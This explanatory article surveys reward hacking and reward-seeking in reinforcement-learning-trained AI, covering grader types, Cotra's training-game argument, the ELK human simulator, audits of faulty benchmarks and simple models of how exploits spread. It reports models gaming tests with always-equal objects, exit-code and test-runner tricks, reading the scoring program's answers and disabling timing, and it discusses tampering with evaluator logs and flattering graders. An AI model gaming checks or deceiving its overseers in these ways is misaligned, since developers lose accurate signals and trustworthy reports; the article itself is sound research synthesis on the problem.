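# Exploitable graders: when training rewards an AI for targeting its grader instead of the task

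## What is a grader, and what does it mean to target it?

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that it tends to score higher next time. The grader may be a person, a second AI model that has learned to produce scores, a set of automatic tests, or a general-purpose AI model instructed to act as judge. The designers use the score as a stand-in for how well the system did the task they intended.

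Graders make mistakes, and training can teach a system to get its score by exploiting them. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they have documented it in boat-racing games, chatbots and coding agents (AI models that write and run software with little supervision). Some researchers worry more that a capable system might learn to model its grader and aim for whatever the grader will approve, doing the intended task only when that wins approval. This is usually called reward-seeking.

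### The training loop

A developer training a language model to fix software might give it a snapshot of some code and a description of a bug. The model reads files, edits them, runs commands and eventually submits a fix. The grader scores the fix, often simply as pass or fail. An algorithm then shifts the model's internal parameters slightly, making the behaviour behind a high score more likely and the behaviour behind a low score less likely. The cycle repeats with new tasks over a very large number of attempts.

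An episode is one attempt at a task, from receiving the task to getting a score. An environment is a family of tasks that share a setting and a grader. A model's policy is what it tends to do in each situation.

The designers' intentions affect the training update only through the score. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, describes environments that developers build from public code repositories. They take a past bug and its fix, reset the code to just before the fix, and reward the model for passing hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. Passing stands in for a correct repair, and training reinforces any behaviour that passes just as it would a real solution. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful hacks during training strengthen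 the tendency to hack.

### Four kinds of grader, and how each goes wrong

A person judges by what they can see. Rogero retells an early case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball but learned to hover in front of it, and the human observer mistook this for a grasp.

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers also train reward models, which score outputs automatically. These models can learn to reward odd things. The best-known example is ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that signal unintentionally favoured outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other outputs to the same problem. The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

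A test suite runs the system's code and compares the results with expected values. Training that uses such checks as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tests take little compute and give consistent results, but they cover only what somebody thought to check, and sometimes they check the wrong thing. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team found some suites that tested something unrelated to the task description and others that accepted only output containing a typo.

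The remaining option is to have another AI model read the output and mark it against a rubric. Such judges can assess things that tests cannot, such as whether a web page looks right. But the Qwen Team reports that judges which only read the source code, without running it, could be exploited through length alone. In the same paper, the team rates expert human review as faithful and hard to game, but expensive. The claw example suggests that the reliability of expert review depends on how closely the expert can look.

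A grader can pass a bad output (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative). *The Verification Horizon* notes that, during training, false positives reinforce incorrect behaviour and false negatives penalise correct behaviour. False negatives can be easy to mistake for a sign that the task is hard. Unclear instructions or mismatched tests were much more common among tasks the Qwen Team's model never solved than among tasks it solved often.

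One faulty line in a test file can produce both errors at once, failing correct programs and passing incorrect ones. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), a set of experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, uses programming problems in which one expected value is wrong, so every correct solution fails a test. An honest agent solves the problem and accepts the failed test, or stops and reports the fault. A cheating agent passes by writing code that returns the wrong value where the test expects it. Writing such code is an exploit, meaning a behaviour that earns reward through a grader's error instead of by doing the intended task.

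### One task, three policies

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the average of the two middle values if the list has even length. The grader is a suite of three tests. The list 3, 1, 2 should give 2. The single number 5 should give 5. The list 9, 7, 8, 1, 4 should give 7. Every list has odd length, so no test covers the even case.

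A task-tracking policy, one that does the intended task, writes a function that handles both cases. It passes all three tests.

A fixed-trick policy reuses a trick that has worked before, such as returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and ignores the median. All three comparisons succeed. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, describes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 doing essentially this on an evaluation task. Other fixed tricks exploit the machinery around the tests. In the coding experiments of *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), some submissions exploited the program's exit code, which signals whether the program succeeded, and others exploited a file that configures the test runner. The researchers inspected 400 flagged submissions by hand, and all of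 them were hacks.

A grader-tracking policy tries to work out what this particular grader will check, perhaps by reading the test file or by guessing from experience that suites like this one use a few short lists. It then writes whatever will satisfy the check, which here might be a function that sorts the list and returns the middle item, with no code for even lengths. This function also passes all three tests.

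Each policy gets full marks, and each gets reinforced. From the scores alone a developer could not say which of them the model had learned. The policies come apart only when the grader changes:

| Grader | Task-tracking policy | Fixed-trick policy | Grader-tracking policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original three tests | passes | passes | passes |
| The same tests, one with a wrong expected value | fails | passes | passes, if it can find out the wrong value |
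| Thorough tests that also block the trick | passes | fails | passes, by writing a correct function |
| A reviewer who reads the code | passes | fails | passes, by writing whatever convinces the reviewer |

The last column is idealised because it assumes that the policy predicts its grader correctly. Under that assumption, the policy always scores at least as well as both rivals, and the argument that training favours it starts from this result.

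### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking means using exploits, whatever the reason. Reward-seeking concerns what guides the behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards.

Reward hacking and reward seeking don't imply each other. The fixed-trick policy hacks without seeking reward, because it needs no idea that a grader exists. Højmark and colleagues give the example of the boat in the game CoastRunners, which learned to circle and crash into targets for points instead of finishing the race, though it had no concept of points or of anyone awarding them. The goblins are a similar case, since a model can be rewarded for a verbal habit without having any idea where the reward comes from.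 The grader-tracking policy seeks reward without hacking when it faces thorough tests, because it then writes a correct median function. As long as the grader is correct, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that simply does what its developers intend.

This is why researchers cannot measure reward-seeking by counting exploits. To tell exploiting and reward-seeking apart, they have to change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. The distinction also matters in practice because a reward-seeker has no defined approval to seek where there is no grader, so its good conduct under supervision is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

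The line between learned habit and reward-seeking is not always clear. Awareness of the training set-up comes in degrees, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given kind of input. A model might rely on habits about pleasing users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders on a coding task that resembles its training. A model can also be wrong about its grader. METR watched o3 repeatedly try to read the answers to a set of programming problems when the task had supplied none. METR counted this as reward hacking, with some hesitation, although the attempts failed and earned nothing. They could as easily have come from an old habit as from a mistaken belief about the scoring.

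### How often frontier models exploit graders

Most of the public evidence comes from evaluations, in which outsiders score a finished model and the score does not change the model. As METR points out, cheating in an evaluation is a sign of what the model learned in training, assuming the two settings are similar.

METR's 2025 cases are hard to explain as misunderstandings. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its submission searched the running scoring program for the correct answer that program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the mechanism that would have timed the work properly. When METR asked o3 whether a plan of this kind adhered to the user's intention, it said no in all 10 trials. Instructions did little to stop it. On a task where o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs, it did so in 70% when asked not to reward hack and in 95% when asked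 to use only the methods the designer likely intended. With 20 runs per wording, those differences are mostly noise.

Hacking rates depended heavily on the task. METR found hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs across HCAST, a broad collection of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. The model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may explain the gap, though those tasks may also have been harder.

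A year later, cheating spoiled METR's (2026) attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust. It detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up.

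Gui tested agents when there was no fix to find. They worked on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, with the network blocked and every trace of the later fix removed from the repository. Nearly every model searched for the fix anyway, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked their answers. That is plausible, but the study observed only finished models, not their training. Its most severe category also includes listing installed libraries and packages, which an engineer might do for innocent reasons, so the total probably includes some ordinary work.

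Figures from inside training are rarer. The Qwen Team ran an automated review of one model's attempts on its training tasks, looking for possible hacking. *The Verification Horizon* reports that 8.25% of attempts tampered with the evaluation machinery and 4.32% retrieved parts of an existing solution. Attempts that tampered passed less often than average (41.47% against 59.99%), perhaps because models tamper when they are stuck. Attempts that retrieved parts of a solution passed more often (72.34%), even though the environment's builders had already hardened it.

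Rates of reward hacking now vary widely between models. The security company Gray Swan ran leading systems through 25 scenarios, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying TechCrunch's reporting, gives rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twenty-five scenarios cover few of the ways a grader can fail, and a model with a low rate could be doing the intended task or could have learned which tricks evaluators look for. It is also unclear whether hacking rises with capability. Rogero finds that two studies report that stronger models generally hack more, each with one developer's models as the exception, while a third reports the opposite.

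Whether training pushes models towards the grader-tracking policy depends on several questions. Why would tracking the grader score higher than doing the task, and how large must a grader's errors be before exploiting them is worthwhile? Do the errors have to be consistent for training to pick them up? Errors scattered over many environments might teach a model one general policy or a set of local tricks, which may or may not transfer between environments. Researchers have started to test whether trained models act on what they believe the grader will reward. Graders may become less reliable as AI systems outperform the people and tests that judge them. Developers can fix a grader when they find a weakness, but training may then reward exploiting another one. It is an open question whether carefully rechecking a few random episodes would be enough to make exploits lower a model's expected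 reward.

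## Why would targeting the grader score better than doing the task?

Suppose an AI system knows the truth about something, and the people scoring it sometimes don't. It can report what it knows, or it can report what those people would conclude from the evidence they have. When the two reports differ, they will give the higher score to the one that matches their own conclusion. How much this favours policies that track the grader depends on how hard the grader is to predict and on what training strengthens when an exploit succeeds.

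### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond. A camera watches the room, and an AI system operates security machinery that is too complicated for the owner to run. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. People judge which forecast videos look good, and the system chooses its actions accordingly. But a plan could swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce a video that looks good.

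If it does, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, or it could not have forecast the video. The researchers want to extract that knowledge with a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center, which published the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. An obvious way to train the reporter is to ask people these questions about scenarios simple enough for them to be sure what happened, and adjust the reporter until it gives the same answers. The hope is that it will then answer honestly about scenarios that people cannot follow.

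Two different reporters do well in this training. A direct translator translates the information inside the predictor into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would conclude from only the video and the actions. Both answer correctly in the simple scenarios. When a clever plan makes the video misleading, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, but the human simulator answers that it is safe.

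The direct translator is a task-tracking policy and the human simulator is a grader-tracking one. If the people who supply the answers never make a mistake, the two reporters score the same. Suppose instead that people get 10 of 1,000 scenarios wrong, in ways a good model of human judgement would predict. A perfect translator then agrees with 990 of the answers and a perfect simulator agrees with all 1,000. Mistakes of this kind never help the translator, because the simulator copies them.

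Christiano and colleagues do not claim that training would produce the simulator. When the two reporters score equally, they say it isn't obvious which one training would find. They reject any training strategy for which they can construct a plausible failure, regardless of how likely that failure is. So the vault example shows that a reporter that misleads people can still score well on human-labelled data, and that human mistakes favour such a reporter in the scoring.

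### Playing the training game

A year later Ajeya Cotra, one of the three researchers, applied similar reasoning to general-purpose systems. In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), she imagines a company that trains a model called Alex by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with people supplying many of the scores. She assumes that Alex becomes a capable planner and comes to understand that it is a model in training. She concludes that training would push Alex to make its behaviour look as desirable as possible to its overseers, while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever it conflicts with getting reward. She calls this playing the training game. The claim is about behaviour and leaves the motive open, since a model might play the game because it wants reward or because high reward helps it get something else it wants.

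In Cotra's examples, human graders fail in different ways, such as being wrong about facts. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have scored better by hiding or softening the discovery. She expects a modern company's staff to have blind spots too.

Some graders are biased. An AI could score higher by adjusting its stated political views to suit a grader, or by seeming kinder and more hardworking than it is, much as a barista earns better tips by being more charming.

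People also tend to underrate harm that comes late, happens rarely or is spread thinly over many people. Subprime loans and air pollution are two of her examples. A model that manages a supply chain could score well by improving the chain's daily efficiency, which everybody sees, while making the chain less able to withstand a rare but costly shortage.

Cotra does not think that white lies and flattery of this sort would be catastrophic in themselves. She worries more that a model with this strategy would eventually try to seize control of its rewards once it was out in the world, but that conclusion needs further assumptions about deployment. Her claim about training scores is narrower but very strong. She argues that straightforward honesty and obedience can at best tie with playing the training game, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty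 or manipulation would raise its reward. If there are even a few such situations, the highest-scoring strategy is to play the game and watch for them.

An error counts against honesty only if the model can notice it. Even so, one noticeable error in a training run of any size is enough for targeting the grader to score higher than honesty. Cotra doubts that ordinary precautions could remove every such error, and expects that models trained with better graders would still target the grader, but in different ways.

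### What the strong claim leaves out

The claim is easier to examine as an inequality that compares the average reward of two equally able policies, one task-tracking and one grader-tracking, over many episodes. The grader-tracking policy earns more in episodes where the grader makes an error that the policy can recognise and exploit. Let p be the share of such episodes, and let g be the selection gap, which is the average difference in expected reward between the exploit and honest work on the same task in those episodes.

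Predicting a grader also has a price. Time and attention spent working out what the grader will reward are not available for the task itself. Let c be the average reward that a policy loses per episode this way. The policy will also sometimes guess wrongly, and try an exploit on a grader that catches it. Let m be the average loss per episode from those mistakes. Grader-tracking earns more when

p × g > c + m

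Suppose that in 2% of episodes the grader makes an error the policy can recognise and exploit, and that in those episodes an exploit scores 0.9 where honest work scores 0.4. Exploiting the error adds 0.5 in those episodes, or 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 per episode on average. If a policy that does the task averages 0.60, one that targets the grader averages 0.61, before subtracting any reward it loses by doing so.

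Targeting the grader can also lower reward. For example, modelling the grader might lower reward by 0.005 per episode. In 1% of episodes, the policy might also detect an error that isn't there and lose 0.8 by trying to exploit it. These losses average 0.013 per episode, which makes the grader-tracking policy worse overall. With half as many false detections, it would be very slightly better.

| Assumptions | p × g | c | m | Net advantage of grader-tracking |
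|---|---|---|---|---|
| No costs | 0.010 | 0 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Modelling cost, wrong guesses in 1% of episodes | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.008 | −0.003 |
| Modelling cost, wrong guesses in 0.5% of episodes | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.004 | +0.001 |

These figures are invented, and nobody has published measured values for all four quantities in a real training run. Still, the strong claim that honesty can "at best tie" holds only if c and m are both zero. If either is above zero, a task-tracking policy scores higher when the errors are rare enough or small enough.

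Setting c and m to zero is defensible for a very capable model. If it could tell in advance when modelling the grader was worth the effort, it would model the grader only then. Cotra compares Alex to a literature student who knows exactly how a professor's politics affect the marks, and thinks Alex would probably understand its situation better than the student understands the marking. Much of the modelling may also take no extra effort, since a good assistant has to work out what people want anyway. So c and m probably shrink as models improve.

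Targeting the grader can also hurt the scores of today's models. When o3 searched for answers that did not exist, it may have guessed wrong about its grader, and the tampering attempts in the Qwen Team's review passed less often than average, for whatever reason. Variety among graders probably makes targeting them harder too. Cold Takes' *Appendices*, published on the blog alongside Cotra's essay, acknowledge that a model may often be less manipulative if it is unsure whether a liberal or a conservative will score its answer. But they add that a model could pick up clues about who is judging, and that some tactics, such as flattery, work on nearly everybody.

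### Would training find the better-scoring policy?

The inequality compares two finished policies, but training adjusts a single policy in response to its own attempts. In a footnote, Cotra explains that when she calls Alex "incentivized" to play the training game, she means only that doing so would earn more reward than the alternatives. She believes training would also find this strategy, but that requires a separate argument. For training to find it, the grader has to make errors, the model has to be able to recognise them, some training attempts have to exploit them, and the resulting updates have to strengthen grader-tracking instead of something narrower.

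The claim that graders make errors is the easiest of these to accept, at least for software graders. The faulty test suites that the Qwen Team found will pass a bad program or fail a good one every time. A serious objection in the case of human graders is that a great many human goals never conflict with reward. People will not knowingly reward a model for hurting them, torturing kittens or making them predictably unhappy. A model that learns early to help people and avoid what they dislike will almost always be rewarded for it. Once it can do so reliably, the pressure to care about reward for its own sake seems very weak. On this view, a model would learn the difference between helping people and getting reward only through something like a mistake that flipped the sign of the reward.

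Defenders of the argument can agree that people punish cruelty reliably, because their case rests on milder conflicts. In almost any complicated episode, a model could do slightly better by thinking about its reward and being a little less forthright. It might play down a small flaw in its work or go along with a mistaken opinion. In terms of the inequality, the objection concerns large gains, which human graders rarely offer, while the defenders point to small gains available in nearly every episode. Both can be right. A gain of 0.02 in half of all episodes gives the same advantage of 0.01 as a gain of 0.5 in 2% of them. However, modelling the grader would reduce the advantage from small gains more, because the policy would have to do it in every episode where it hoped for one. Each task also has a threshold below which an exploit isn't worth trying.

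The model must also be able to recognise the error. Cotra ranks systems by situational awareness, meaning how well they understand what they are and the forces acting on them. Simple video-game characters are at the bottom, followed by GPT-3, a 2020 language model with superficial knowledge of itself, then laboratory mice, dogs that know it is safer to steal food when nobody is looking, and schoolchildren. She expected a model capable of scientific research to rank above all of these. Its training would include a lot of human feedback, from which it could learn what people notice and miss, and it would know a lot about machine learning because its developers would want it to do research in that field.

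When she wrote, no model was close to this. Since then, o3 has shown that a model can recognise some errors when it can see the scoring code. Detecting a person's political bias from the way they phrase a question is a different skill, and success with code is only weak evidence that a model has it.

A model may recognise an error and still never exploit it. In the vault example, the reporter learns from answers people have already supplied, so every mistaken answer pulls it towards the mistake, even if it would never have made that mistake itself. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens only what the model actually does. If a model would try a particular exploit once in every 1,000 attempts, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of including it, and 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include it.

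A successful exploit can become self-reinforcing. The appendices on Cold Takes discuss a model that breaks into the company's own systems, perhaps to edit the logs its evaluators read or change the website where they enter their scores. If the model tries this once, even as an experiment, the update will strengthen whatever inclination led to the attempt, unless somebody notices and penalises it. The appendices describe such tampering as more speculative than playing on people's biases, since people would find it alarming and would probably punish it.

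One argument against this step is that a model might understand its grader perfectly and still have no inclination to exploit it. Neuroscientists know that electrical stimulation of the brain can be highly rewarding, and the brain very probably does some form of reinforcement learning, yet they don't implant electrodes in their own brains. If a model never exploited its grader, training would have no exploitation to reinforce.

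The objection is right that the ability to exploit a grader produces no training update on its own. But a neuroscientist can go a whole lifetime without trying the electrode, whereas a model in training makes an enormous number of attempts and, because it chooses its actions partly at random, will sometimes do unusual things. The point is mostly settled for coding tasks, where frontier models do try exploits. It is less clear how often a model in training tries the subtle manipulation in many of Cotra's examples.

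The last condition is the hardest to establish. An update strengthens whatever produced the successful attempt, which could be any of several things. A model that returns the always-equal object might be following a habit, or it might have reasoned about what the test checks. If the same trick keeps working, the habit is enough to score well.

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts the motives that could do about equally well in training into three families. A model might want reward, or something closely tied to it. It might have a long-term goal of its own and pursue reward only as a means to that goal, which researchers call scheming. Or it might have a mix of narrower motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together. Since all three score about the same, something other than the score must determine which one emerges.

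A model may develop a general desire for reward because it is a single, simple goal that applies in every context, so training may reinforce it in more places than any local habit. A schemer also needs to reason about when to stop pursuing reward, and because it never uses that reasoning in training, the ability might fade. These are only plausibility arguments, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that reward-seeking models will arise. It treats fixed habits, such as hard-coding the answers to faulty tests, as a separate problem that it suspects is less dangerous.

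A model that "wants reward" could care about its reward for the whole episode, or only about the credit that training assigns to its current action. When the grader gives one score at the end, as is standard for language models, these two motives lead to the same behaviour until the model gains control over its own scoring.

Developers can also reduce the advantage of grader-tracking by changing the instructions. In a technique called inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may use the exploit, so an obedient model can use it without going against anybody's wishes. Redwood Research notes that such techniques can let a well-intentioned model score close to the maximum, even though the grader is as faulty as before.

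Whether many successful exploits produce one general policy depends on transfer, which is how much an update made in one environment changes behaviour in another.

### Could training favour honesty anyway?

Even if a grader-tracking policy would earn more reward, training might still settle on an honest one. One reason is that honesty may be simpler. A model that says what it believes needs only one set of beliefs, while a deceptive one also has to keep track of the beliefs it pretends to hold, and people find elaborate lies tiring. In her appendices on Cold Takes, Cotra concedes that this could decide the outcome if honesty earned almost as much reward. But she expects it to earn significantly less because human blind spots are large, and she points out that people do lie when the stakes are high enough, as undercover agents do.

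The disagreement therefore depends on what "almost as much" means. In the worked example, the honest policy earns 0.60 and the grader-tracking policy earns 0.61 before costs, so the honest policy earns more than 98% as much. A modest preference for simplicity might outweigh that difference, but probably not one ten times larger.

It is also uncertain whether honesty is simpler. Christiano and colleagues examine training methods that penalise complexity, which would act like another term on the right-hand side of the inequality. This penalty may favour the direct translator when the predictor is small, but it could favour the human simulator when the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, and the size of that model is fixed. The translator only has to know how each human concept appears inside the predictor, but as the predictor grows,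 this could become more complicated than imitating a person.

They find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, though they construct cases where the penalty also fails. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reports on a later contest for solutions, discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator can also earn this reward, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a person would find believable.

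Another hope is that a model will acquire a general dislike of trickery early in training, when it is clumsy and people catch and penalise its tricks, and will keep that dislike once it is skilled enough to get away with them. Similarly, most children learn not to steal at an age when adults can easily catch them, and most don't become thieves later. Cotra thinks the model might instead pick up some other early attitude that went along with high scores, such as curiosity, and she doubts that a dislike of trickery would survive "consistent and significant rewards for deception". She also thinks the comparison with a child is misleading, because a language model has already read a great deal before reinforcement learning begins, quite possibly including papers on reinforcement learning, and might start aiming at reward almost immediately.

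Her first reply is stronger than her second. Reading about reward gives a model the concept, but the model still needs a reason to act on it. Whether rewards for deception are consistent and significant depends on p and g, which vary with the task and the grader.

Some researchers are optimistic for a more general reason. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters, has often worked better than theory led people to expect. For instance, models with far more parameters than training examples turned out to generalise well. The reply on Cold Takes is that "working well" in these cases means getting a high score, or doing what would have got a high score in a new setting. That doesn't address the worry that a high score no longer indicates good behaviour. Cotra considers it a brittle bet that training will be powerful enough to produce a transformative model and yet favour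 honesty when honesty predictably gets a lower score.

She describes evidence that would change her mind. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red, and then reward it for something that seems to require that ability, such as approaching red objects. Before training, they would predict that the model would instead learn some other specific behaviour, such as approaching purple objects, because gradient descent would more naturally produce it. If such predictions came true repeatedly in many areas, she would take seriously the idea that researchers can foresee when training won't produce a higher-scoring strategy. She thought the models of 2022 were too limited for her to learn much about the training game itself from simple, realistic experiments. Newer models can recognise at least some of their graders' mistakes, so researchers no longer have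 to use coloured objects as a substitute.

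## How large must grader errors be before exploiting them pays?

Exploiting a grader raises a model's reward on a task whenever the grader passes the exploit more often than the model's honest work. Suppose a set of tests catches a certain cheat nine times out of ten. On an easy programming task, where the model's honest work passes 90% of the time, cheating lowers its expected reward. On a task so hard that honest work passes only 5% of the time, the same cheat, caught just as often, doubles the expected reward. Even a grader that is almost always right can therefore reward the exploit more if honest work rarely passes.

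### The threshold on a single task

The inequality in the previous section averaged over a whole training run. On a single task, if working out what the grader will accept takes no effort, only how often honest work passes and how often the exploit passes matter. The difference between these two rates is the selection gap.

| Task | Honest work passes | Exploit passes | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
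| Easy | 90% | 10% | −0.80 |
| Moderate | 30% | 10% | −0.20 |
| Hard | 5% | 10% | +0.05 |
| Impossible | 0% | 10% | +0.10 |

A grader's average error rate is a poor guide to either number. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a study of faulty automatic checkers, defines the false-positive rate as the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. This rate depends on which wrong answers are tested. Suppose a checker is tested on 10,000 wrong answers and accepts only the ten that are blank. Its false-positive rate is 0.1%, yet a policy that always submits a blank answer passes every time. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, describes an experiment in which 88% of the wrong answers that an automatic judge accepted were empty.

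Grader errors also affect how often honest work passes. If a model solves a task in 25% of its attempts, but the tests reject four out of five correct solutions, honest work passes 5% of the time. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* ties reward hacking more directly to false positives than to false negatives, but false negatives lower the pass rate that an exploit has to beat.

### Tasks that honest work cannot pass

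If honest work never passes, any exploit that sometimes passes has a positive selection gap, even if it works only once in a thousand tries. Researchers built such tasks on purpose, as in the programming problems with one wrong expected value described earlier, but developers also build them by accident.

The best public evidence on grader errors comes from audits of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. The model receives the bug report and the code but not the tests that will judge its fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected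 many correct fixes. For example, one set of tests imported a function by a name that the bug report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the bug report left out, and 5.1% had other faults.

The headline figure applies only to problems chosen because a strong model struggled with them. It amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and 362 problems were not audited. The selection also left out almost all problems whose tests pass every submission, because o3 would have passed them every time.

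OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated pipeline with a researcher's final review classed 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken (27.4%), and human engineers classed 249 (34.1%). Most of the fault types cause good work to be rejected: tests are too strict, or prompts omit what the tests require or point to the wrong behaviour. Tests that let incomplete fixes through were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the pipeline and 9.4% according to the engineers. A separate audit of the whole set, described in the LessWrong discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

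These are evaluations, and training environments may be better or worse. But developers build many training environments from code repositories in the same way, and the audits show how often careful people produce tests that a correct solution fails.

If a task's grader rejects good work, a model can learn from the task only when some shortcut passes. On SWE-bench Verified, one such shortcut was memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If this had happened in training, the update would have strengthened the model's recall of how the project's developers had solved the problem.

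*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay about why current models hack so often, gives an example from mathematics. Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to its FrontierMath benchmark, even though expert mathematicians had reviewed the problems. If a developer trained on a problem whose answer key was wrong, a model that reasoned correctly could not earn the reward.

The essay says developers look for tasks at the "edge of competence", which a model usually fails on one attempt but passes at least once in 64. If honest work passes one attempt in 64, or about 1.6%, an exploit only has to pass more often than that to outscore it. So even a weak exploit can outscore honest work on the tasks that teach a model most. Admitting defeat helps only if the environment rewards it. The author suspects that many environments reward a model for quickly reporting that a file is missing,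 but not for concluding after very long work that a task is impossible. The author calls these guesses speculative and has no direct evidence about what the environments reward.

### How fast an exploit spreads

A positive selection gap means that training favours the exploit, but the exploit might take longer to spread than the training run lasts. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how long it takes.

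Let p now stand for the share of attempts on a task that use the exploit, with honest work making up the rest. Let g be the selection gap. If each behaviour's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average reward, then

dp/dt = p × (exploit's reward − average reward)

The average reward is p times the exploit's reward plus (1 − p) times the reward for honest work. Substituting this gives

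dp/dt = p(1 − p)g

The equation is simpler in terms of the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which are zero when the exploit and honest work are equally common. The log-odds grow at a rate of dp/dt divided by p(1 − p), which equals the selection gap, g. They therefore rise in a straight line with slope g.

If one attempt in 10,000 uses the exploit at the start, its log-odds are about −9.2, so it takes 9.2 / g units of time to reach half of all attempts. The number of training steps in a unit depends on the learning rate.

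| Starting share of the exploit | Time to reach one half, g = 0.05 | Time to reach one half, g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92 | 9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 184 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 276 | 28 |

In this model, an exploit's rarity offers little protection. Making the exploit 100 times rarer, from one in 10,000 to one in a million, lengthens the wait by only half, while a gap ten times larger cuts it to a tenth.

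The gap in pass rates between the exploit and honest work can shrink as the model gets better at the task. Suppose honest work improves steadily from a 5% pass rate to 10% over 50 units of time, while the exploit stays at 10%. The log-odds of the exploit rise by 1.25, which takes it from 1 attempt in 10,000 to about 3.5 in 10,000. Once honest work passes more than 10% of the time, the exploit declines. So a hard task can briefly favour an exploit without the exploit ever becoming common.

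The model's main weakness is its assumption that training raises the log-odds of the exploit at a constant rate g. The simplest policy-gradient training moves parameters in the direction that raises average reward. If a single parameter controls the log-odds, they grow at p(1 − p)g, so a rare exploit contributes almost nothing to each update. The time for the exploit's probability to rise from one in 10,000 to one half then grows from 9.2 / g to roughly 10,000 / g. Rarity becomes a strong protection, since an exploit 100 times rarer takes about 100 times as long to reach one half.

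In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) track the log-odds of hacks against correct answers during this kind of training, assuming that the grader accepts every correct answer. Hacks and correct answers both earn full reward, so reward alone doesn't favour either. Moya et al. find that the growth rate of the log-odds contains the factor A(1 − A), where A is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. The rate is therefore small when the grader accepts almost no answers or almost all of them.

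Two effects determine whether hacks become more common relative to correct answers. One always favours hacks, because the more common they are among accepted answers, the more they influence the next update. The other can favour either, depending on whether the changes that make correct answers more likely than rejected ones also make hacks more likely than correct answers. In Moya and colleagues' simulations of this kind of training, the outcome depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. At 10%, correctness rose along with reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

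They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, with a grader that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so the model could hack the grader by copying it. They first fine-tuned the model to give correct answers 30% of the time and hacks 30% of the time. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the grader accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Hacking took over almost completely, but the hack was already common before reinforcement learning and required only copying.

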